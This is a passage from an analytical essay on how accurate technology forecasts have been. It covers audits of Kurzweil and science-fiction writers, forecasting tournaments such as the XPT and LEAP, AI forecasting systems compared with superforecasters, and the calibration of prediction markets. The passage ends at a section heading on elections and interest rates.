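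Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in depth and study their mistakes, while poor ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. This resembles Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs and is plausible for the same reasons. But the audit can only suggest this conclusion, because it includes so few accurate forecasters, all chosen because they were accurate.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks publicly reviews his own dated forecasts. In 2018 he gave many of them as "by" or "no earlier than" a certain year, and Brooks (2023) counted 14 that had been entirely accurate so far. A "no earlier than 2019" forecast comes true if nothing happens in 2018, so his score partly rewards expecting slow progress, just as Kurzweil's method rewards expecting fast progress. Readers can at least see this from the dates.

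### Science-fiction writers did better

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took a more favorable view of long-range forecasting in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The article reports on a study he commissioned from Arb Research on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction and graded the forecasts in it. The table shows the forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead.

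| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the unclear ones | Share right, counting them as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how far each forecast departed from what people expected at the time. Of the most difficult forecasts, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein only 1 of 17. In 1964, Asimov correctly forecast that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, with a crewed mission in preparation, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have found one, which guaranteed that one of the two forecasts would be correct.

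Karnofsky concludes that people who think about the future reasonably carefully can get 40% to 50% of interesting forecasts right, even decades ahead, and that their usual mistake is overconfidence. He had reason to want this to be true, because he was arguing for taking long-range AI forecasts seriously.

Luu replied that a near miss is still a miss, and that some of the statements Arb scored as right weren't forecasts. One was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sports, another said that something "may well" happen, and others said only that an existing trend would continue. Luu also pointed out that Arb itself described the forecasts as usually very vague.

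The first objection doesn't change much, because all three writers still score between 28% and 40% when every unclear forecast is counted as wrong (last column of the table). The second objection could matter more, because nobody has regraded the whole set by Luu's rules, though Luu accepts that the writers would still score well above the futurists.

The evidence doesn't establish that the writers did better because nobody was paying them for foresight. Different people graded the two groups by different rules, and most of the writers' forecasts had no date, so Arb had to assign one. A forecast with no date is easier to get right than one made for 2009.

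### Earlier audits of technology forecasts

Older audits also give very different results. In the 1980s the management scientist Steven Schnaars collected hundreds of predictions about technology trends from 1970s books, magazines and industry reports. About 80% were wrong, whether or not an expert had made them, according to a book quoted in the blog post *How accurate are the experts on TV?* Karnofsky mentions two other studies that found 76% and 37% of forecasts accurate. These differences reflect how difficult the forecasts were and how strictly people graded them more than how accurate forecasters are in general.

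The most informative of these audits concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn had co-founded. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade the list, and they judged about 45% of it accurate. The forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers scored well, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored badly.

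This case is useful because Kahn and Wiener gave some idea of how sure they were, writing that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant that over 90 of the 100 would happen. The sentence could mean only that they agreed each one had a good chance. But they then list 25 "less likely" innovations and give these even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That allows for probabilities up to about 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 were even more likely.

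If they had given each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 happened, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. If they meant only 65%, the score would be about 0.29. Either way they were overconfident, but 45% is a respectable hit rate for a list with so many radical ideas. It would have been accurate to tell a client that about half of the list would happen.

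Kahn and Wiener also said that the book wasn't "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser thinks this describes their broad scenarios, not the numbered list. Gartner's analysts and Ericsson's managers have defended their own forecasts much as Kahn and Wiener did.

### Can a forecaster be usefully wrong?

Some of Kurzweil's admirers say that hit rates are the wrong measure. If bold forecasts all come true ten years late, people who listened still heard about the right technologies before everybody else.

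The best evidence for this is neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. For 2009, Kurzweil forecast growing interest in neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection. Luu marked the forecast wrong, noting that interest in neural networks took off in 2012. Kurzweil also forecast that both would be widely used by 2019, and Luu marked that wrong too, because genetic algorithms were not. These grades follow Luu's rules, but a reader who started working on neural networks in 1999 because of Kurzweil would have done extremely well.

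Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test has also held up better than the criticism of it. In 2010, IEEE Spectrum reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought his schedule highly unrealistic. By 2026, more than a billion people were using chatbots that converse fluently. He was less accurate about the method, since he expected researchers to reach that point by reverse-engineering the human brain.

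The same books also predicted carbon-nanotube computers, convincing virtual touch and rapidly lengthening lives, none of which arrived on time. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought his software forecasts had been much better than those about hardware and biology. Knowing this would help a buyer, but it was only visible afterward.

Luu objects that a forecaster deserves credit for boldness only if some of the bold forecasts come true. On the Wikipedia list, Kurzweil's successes tended to be safe ones, such as the world economy not collapsing and more people getting cochlear implants. Rennie makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's most famous success, his 1990 forecast that people would use portable computers to reach worldwide networks of information. In 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on the Minitel network to look up phone numbers and send messages.

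It is also hard to show that forecasts are merely late. Armstrong notes that many of Kurzweil's forecasts stay true once they become true, so his score will rise over time even if his method is no good. Finding in 2039 that most of the 2019 forecasts have come true would not alone show that he forecast better than anyone else.

*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its author's reading of old forecasts, takes the reasonable middle position that futurists have been better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible, but too optimistic about when, and poor at guessing which products would sell. These are impressions, not a systematic count, but Kurzweil's record fits them fairly well.

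If that is right, the value of a bold forecaster depends on who is listening. An investor who can put a little money into 20 technologies may need only one to succeed, and can wait. A company that must choose one product to launch next year needs to know the date and the likely demand, which futurists tend to get wrong. Rennie gives the example of a business that relied on self-driving cars or phones that translate speech arriving by 2009. Singularity University sold its nine-day course to executives, many of whom have to make the second kind of decision.

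## Forecasting tournaments and their record on technology

Kurzweil's graders disagreed about what his forecasts meant, which ones to count and how to treat near misses. Organisers of forecasting tournaments settle these matters by asking every entrant the same resolvable questions and announcing the scoring rule before anyone makes a forecast, so forecasters gain nothing from vague wording.

### How a tournament works

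Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner* (2025) is a typical technology question. It concerned the ARC Prize, a competition in which AI systems solve abstract reasoning puzzles. Forecasters could answer from 18 July 2025 until early November, and the question specified which column of the public leaderboard would determine the answer.

Entrants give a probability for each possible answer and can usually change it until the question closes. Many organisers score every day's forecast and average the results, which rewards people for being right early. If a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens, someone who says 80% throughout gets a Brier score of 0.04. Someone who says 50% for 90 days and then 99% for the last ten gets a worse score, 0.225, although their final forecast was better.

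The organisers then combine the individual forecasts, often by taking the median. If five people say 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 60%, the mean is 17% but the median is 7%, so one extreme answer has little effect. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for both methods on the same questions. For superforecasters, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123. The gap was larger for members of the public, who give extreme answers more often. Their median scored 0.1450 and their mean 0.1586.

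Some organisers also push the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, their reasons together justify more than 70%. One common formula replaces the combined probability p with:

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, a 70% forecast rises to 84%. If all ten people read the same article, though, their forecasts rest on the same evidence, and the adjustment makes the result overconfident. The right value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which organisers estimate from earlier questions.

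Combined forecasts are usually well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### The intelligence agencies' tournament

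In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament to find the most accurate ways of forecasting world events. Five research teams submitted daily probabilities on the same questions, about 500 in total. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, randomly assigned some to work alone and others in groups, and gave some about an hour's training in probability. Each year they put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

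According to Tetlock, the project's combined forecasts beat those of an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

The tournament's most famous result is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. Some of that gap probably reflects how the forecasts were combined rather than the forecasters' skill. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the agencies, while the Good Judgment Project's came from the best of its statistical methods for combining forecasts.

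Another dispute is about how much of the superforecasters' success was luck, since anyone picked for a good year is likely to do worse the next. According to Tetlock, about 30% of superforecasters dropped out of the top 2% from one year to the next. If their success had been pure luck, about 98% would have dropped out. Most of them clearly had skill, but a single year's ranking misidentified a fair number.

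The tournament is a poor guide to technology forecasting because most of its questions were about politics, conflict and economics, and nearly all resolved within about a year. Companies usually want technology forecasts that look further ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, tried longer-range forecasting in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer-term technical and political developments. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

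Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the two groups did. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
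| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition math problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress in the same kind of language model produced all four results, so they weren't independent. If they had been, superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. It is fairer to count them as one or two surprises, and a calibrated forecaster should expect a few surprises in 38 questions. The main evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI is that their errors on AI went in one direction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another example. The superforecasters'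 median forecast for the cost of training the most expensive AI system by 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

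In all these cases, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A buyer choosing between them in 2022 would have had to know which technologies were about to speed up.

### What simple rules achieved

Superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who did about as well as the bottom 3% of participants in the tournament. But the typical individual participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had also lost to simple rules.

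The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

Extending a trend costs almost nothing, so a company should ask what a paid forecast adds to it. But extending a trend requires several years of data, which a very new market doesn't have. It also fails when the trend changes, which is when a forecast is most valuable.

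The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. Someone with an excellent two-year record may be the best person to ask about the next two years, but that record is weak evidence that their twenty-year forecasts are accurate.

### Why skilled forecasters doubted AI

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They also remembered other technologies, such as the internet, that had added less to economic growth than promised. McCluskey found this understandable, since someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration.

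If he is right, exaggerated forecasts can cause errors even among people who never believed them. The superforecasters had learned to discount technology hype, and they did so for a technology that soon exceeded most forecasts. But this is one participant's explanation, and the superforecasters may have just followed their usual practice of expecting little change.

The "experts" in the XPT were also not necessarily leading AI researchers. McCluskey, who met only some of the participants, noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wrote that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI would improve quickly.

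### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Most forecasts were far below the warnings of AI company leaders. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics.

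Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared forecasts on some of the shorter-term questions with what had happened by October 2026. The table shows results from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
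| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of each group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

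Todd chose which questions to discuss and had an argument to make, so his table isn't a full accuracy report. But he also lists his own errors, and the large errors on the two tests strongly support his main conclusion. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts underestimated it less.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 doesn't look bad, with a Brier score of 0.16. Near-term forecasts did much worse. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one in 2026, which earns a score of 0.90.

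Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and he didn't know which rate would continue, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the numbers the two rates implied. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4%, a person may expect it to reach 6%, 8% and 10% next. If the score instead doubles each time, it will reach 8%, 16% and 32%.

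Forecasters haven't underestimated everything about AI. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The best score was 72% when they made their predictions, and they expected about 90% by the end of the year, but it finished closer to 80%. Some had soundly reasoned that AI companies would train their models specifically to do well on the test, but the forecasters gave this argument too much weight.

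### What tournaments reward

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but many tournaments award prizes by rank, so a forecaster can sometimes improve their chance of winning by giving a forecast they don't believe. Suppose someone is slightly behind the leader with one question left, and both believe the event has a 10% chance. If both say 10%, the leader is certain to win. If the trailing forecaster says 60% instead, they will probably finish further back, but they will win if the event happens, which raises their chance of the prize from zero to 10%.

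The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, offers $5,000 in prizes and adds new questions every week. Its prizes create a small version of the contest incentive that pushes economic forecasters away from the consensus. In the fall 2026 edition, the prize pool grows by $2,500 if the site's combined forecast beats that of a guest, Kiko Llaneras. This bonus gives participants a reason to improve the combined forecast as well as their own rank.

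Tournaments with more questions reward gambling less, because luck matters less over 500 questions than over 50. The Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions a season. Only two of the top ten finishers in spring 2026 were in the top ten partway through the summer edition, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Organisers also prefer questions that resolve soon, since they can't pay a winner until they know the answer. This suits elections and interest rates better than ten-year technology plans. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, where outcomes take decades and nobody knows which early signs to trust. Tetlock did more than anyone else to popularise forecasting tournaments, so his agreement carries weight.

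The XPT's organisers tried to get around the delay by paying participants for arguments that persuaded others, accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a smaller pandemic, and correct guesses about what other participants would forecast. Guesses about others' forecasts can be scored quickly, but a person can guess well by knowing the conventional view instead of the facts. In 2022 the conventional view of AI was too cautious. The participants who were best at guessing others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, but this doesn't show that those estimates were right.

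### AI systems against superforecasters

Until recently, an accurate forecast required a team of skilled people to spend hours on each question. The Forecasting Research Institute created ForecastBench to test whether AI systems can do the same work. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. Half of the questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and a program generates the other half from databases of stock prices, economic statistics and similar figures.

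In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often need judgment about one-off events.

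Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasts, rejected the claim, pointing out that the superforecasters had answered one set of questions in July 2024 and the AI systems had answered later ones. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment adds that the humans had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the organisers agree that comparisons with the 2024 baseline grow less reliable over time. They planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

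Another problem is that ForecastBench gives entrants a market price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested whether any forecaster had improved on that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Repeating the price would have scored 70.93.

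The accuracy of the baseline models on market questions came mostly from the humans and programs that had set the market price. A company asking about a niche technology will usually have no such price to start from. The strongest systems may cope better without one than the baseline models do, and AI systems match superforecasters on the database questions, which don't come from prediction markets. But the database questions have plenty of past data, which new technologies also lack.

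Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which humans and bots answer the same questions during the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Humans still took the top four individual places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in the public Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on political and social questions.

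These results suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-term, yes-or-no questions. They have been tested much less on five-year technology forecasts, and so far they have tended to underestimate AI, as superforecasters have.

### The missing comparison with paid forecasts

The most useful test for clients would put the same questions to tournament forecasters and to Gartner, McKinsey or a professional futurist. None of the tournaments described here did this. They compared superforecasters with experts, the public, AI systems, simple rules and market prices.

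The closest comparison comes from finance. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, starting with November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Its example is September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast at 100% is very weak evidence of who forecasts better, because the difference in scores is tiny. A forecast of 92% would have a Brier score of 0.0064 and a forecast of 100% a score of zero, where lower is better. If the Fed had not cut rates, the scores would have been 0.85 and 1.

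Without a shared set of questions, Nucleus Research's self-reported accuracy of 94.2% can't be fairly compared with superforecasters' published Brier scores, because both measures depend heavily on how hard the questions were. Suppose one forecaster answers questions about events that each have a 95% chance, and says 90% every time. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but has an expected hit rate of 95% and an expected Brier score of 0.05. Another forecaster correctly says 60% for events that each have a 60% chance. Nobody could do better without more information, but the expected hit rate is 60% and the expected Brier score is 0.24.

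ForecastBench has a real example of the same problem. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 resolved market questions was 0.083, better than the 0.100 scored by the market price on the day forecasts were due. On all the resolved market questions, which include many that the AI systems answered later, the price scored about 0.077, so a score of 0.083 on that larger set would have been worse than the market's.

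The benchmark's organisers correct for this by subtracting the market's score on each question from the forecaster's. Even so, the superforecasters' published result fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, though they had made no new forecasts. The organisers convert scores to a 100-point scale that depends on the average difficulty of all questions, and that average had changed. Paid technology forecasts have no market price to subtract and usually don't include probabilities, so nobody can make a similar correction for them.

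A fair test would have to start on the day a firm publishes its forecasts. An independent organiser would rewrite each forecast as a resolvable question and ask the firm for a probability. The February 2024 search forecast, for example, might become "Will searches per American desktop user, as Datos measures them, be at least 25% lower in the last quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2023?" On the same day, the organiser would put the question to a group of superforecasters, an AI system and the experts who normally advise clients. None of them would see the others' answers. The organiser would also record the forecast produced by extending the current trend, since that method has been more accurate than most individual forecasters.

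The firm shouldn't supply all the questions, because it picks forecasts that attract attention and might do worse on them than on its ordinary advice. Clients could supply half, based on decisions they face. Participants would forecast market sizes as ranges instead of single numbers.

A test also needs enough questions to tell the two sides apart. Suppose one side's Brier scores are better by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The test would then need about 125 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because questions about the same technology tend to have related outcomes, as the AI benchmarks in the XPT did. A test that covered only AI from 2022 to 2026 would probably favor the most optimistic forecasters, while one that covered only the metaverse or green hydrogen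 would favor the least optimistic.

Analyst firms have little reason to take part in forecasting tournaments. They could advertise a win, but many clients already renew without seeing a track record, and a competitor would advertise a loss.

### Firms that sell calibrated forecasts

A small industry sells forecasts from people and AI systems with measured records. Good Judgment works for governments, companies and charities. It says in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that even its most basic projects typically use 16 or more superforecasters per question, who can update their forecasts and explain them in writing. Metaculus provides clients with professional forecasters and runs tournaments for them. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts.

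According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters for one question costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 212 sources and answered 7% in five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. These forecasts are close, but they may share the same mistakes, and nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right. If an $8 forecast is as accurate as a team's, though, most companies can afford a second opinion on any forecast they have bought.

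These sellers have commercial interests too. Good Judgment benefits if clients think human forecasters are still needed, while AI companies benefit from the opposite belief. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, a claim that helps sell the system whether or not another customer could repeat the result. Unlike in most technology forecasting, though, independent tournaments score some of these firms' forecasts, and clients can look up the results.

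Accuracy on tournament questions may not carry over to the questions companies ask. A company usually wants to know what will happen if it does something, such as how sales would change if it launched a product a year early. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a better test. Good Judgment says AI systems also still struggle to turn a client's vague worry into a clear, resolvable question.

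Calibrated forecasts are also hard for managers to use to protect themselves from blame. A manager can cite Gartner without explaining who it is, but may have to explain who superforecasters are, as Alexander points out. He expects AI forecasts to be easier to sell, because people find a precise probability more natural from a machine and can learn to recognise a brand.

Buyers can still reject a forecast they don't like. Alexander supports a campaign for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, and he asked the AI forecasters for the probability of such a treaty, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems do well and kept supporting the campaign. His reason was fair, since forecasters have a poor record on AI, but he admitted that he had rejected the forecasts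 the first time they seriously challenged his views.

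## Prediction markets on technology

A forecasting tournament needs somebody to fund the prizes, but on a prediction market, traders who are wrong pay those who are right. The best-known markets are Polymarket, which settles trades on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, which has a US federal license. Both sell contracts on AI models and technology companies.

### How a price becomes a probability

A Yes contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the reverse. On 13 October 2026, Polymarket traders put Google's chance of having the month's best AI model at 70% and Anthropic's at 23%, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026).

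Suppose a trader buys 100 Google contracts at 70 cents each, for $70. If Google wins, the trader gets $100. Someone who thinks Google has an 80% chance of winning expects to gain $10 on average. Someone who thinks the chance is only 60% can buy 100 No contracts for $30 and also expects to gain $10. Buying Google contracts pushes their price up and buying No contracts pushes it down, and the price settles where the money on the two sides balances. Google won, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), so the 70% forecast implied by the price had a Brier score of 0.09.

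The balancing price isn't always the traders' average belief. According to the theory summarized in *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), the two match if traders limit their bets by maximizing the expected logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs spread evenly around the average. If traders instead ignore risk and stake everything, a price of p fits any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 70 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 49% to 91%. Few people bet so recklessly, but wealthy and bold traders do move prices more than others.

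### Fees, thin trading, long waits and long shots

Until April 2025, Kalshi charged a fee to "takers", the traders who accept somebody else's offer. For a contract with price P in dollars, the fee was:

fee = $0.07 × P × (1 − P)

The trading fee on 100 contracts at 70 cents is $1.47. A buyer would expect a profit only if they put the chance above 71.5%, and someone betting against Google only if they put it below 68.5%. Nobody therefore has a financial reason to correct the price if it is wrong by less than about 1.5 percentage points.

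Thin trading leaves much larger errors uncorrected. In a 2026 snapshot, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which had a December 2027 deadline, showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Traders had staked about $52,000 on that range. A Yes contract cost 11.1 cents and a No contract 96.8 cents, so the 7% was only the midpoint between 3.2% and 11.1%. A trader who was sure that the real chance was 4%, or 10%, could not have profited by buying either contract at those prices.

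Long-term contracts tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract says that a technology will arrive within five years, and Yes costs 10 cents. A trader who is certain it won't arrive can buy No at 90 cents and make 11% over the five years, or about 2.1% a year. A savings account may pay more, so unless the exchange pays interest, the price can stay at 10 cents even if everyone knows the event is impossible.

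Many traders also overpay for cheap contracts on unlikely events. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. A small error in the probability can cause a large loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price overstates the probability by only two percentage points, but buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

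Together these distortions push prices toward 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method converts each price p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and finds the multiplier b on the log-odds that best fits the outcomes. A multiplier above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average multiplier was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away. Applying the 1.32 multiplier alone turns a 10-cent price into a 5% chance and a 70-cent price into a 75% chance.

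Market prices for distant events are underconfident, unlike most of the forecasters discussed earlier. The price of a cheap contract on a dramatic event next year therefore usually overstates the event's probability.

### Accuracy on Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before the outcome. It counted a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets resolved No, so someone who knew nothing and always answered No would have been right 74% of the time.

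Fan and colleagues looked instead at events that did happen. They dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, by the first news report of each. One day earlier, prices had correctly predicted only 56% of them, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions in the study. They also used groups of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran in February 2026, a contract for a strike by the end of that month cost 20 cents, and one for a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year but unlikely that month. Across 282 such groups, only about one eighth of the information in prices was about timing.

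That is discouraging for technology buyers, who often know that something is coming and want to know when. Product launches resemble military strikes more than central-bank meetings, because outsiders rarely know the date in advance. But Fan and colleagues did not study launches, so the comparison is only an inference.

Kalshi's researchers published a more favorable result in August 2026. Across 2.3 million bets, they found a Brier score of 0.02 just before markets closed and 0.09 three months earlier, according to *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026). Hoffman compares these scores with those of superforecasters, but the superforecasters answered different questions. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, two thirds of Kalshi prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, and questions that easy produce low Brier scores even without much forecasting skill.

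*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton student's thesis, covers 188,509 Polymarket markets. To account for easy questions, it uses a skill score, which measures how far a forecaster improves on a simple benchmark such as always predicting the overall share of Yes outcomes. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect foresight. The skill score was 0.40 overall, 0.57 for politics and 0.26 for sports, so prices are informative, but much less so for sports.

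In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) conclude that Polymarket mainly gathers information rather than merely attracting attention, because high-quality markets held 68.2% of the money in their sample of 679 large markets. They classed a market as high-quality if its price a week before the outcome was within 25 points of the result (0 or 100). But a market priced at 70% always fails this test, even if it is perfectly calibrated, because its price is at least 30 points from either result. The 68.2% therefore mostly measures how much money was in markets whose outcome was already fairly clear.

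### Elections and interest rates

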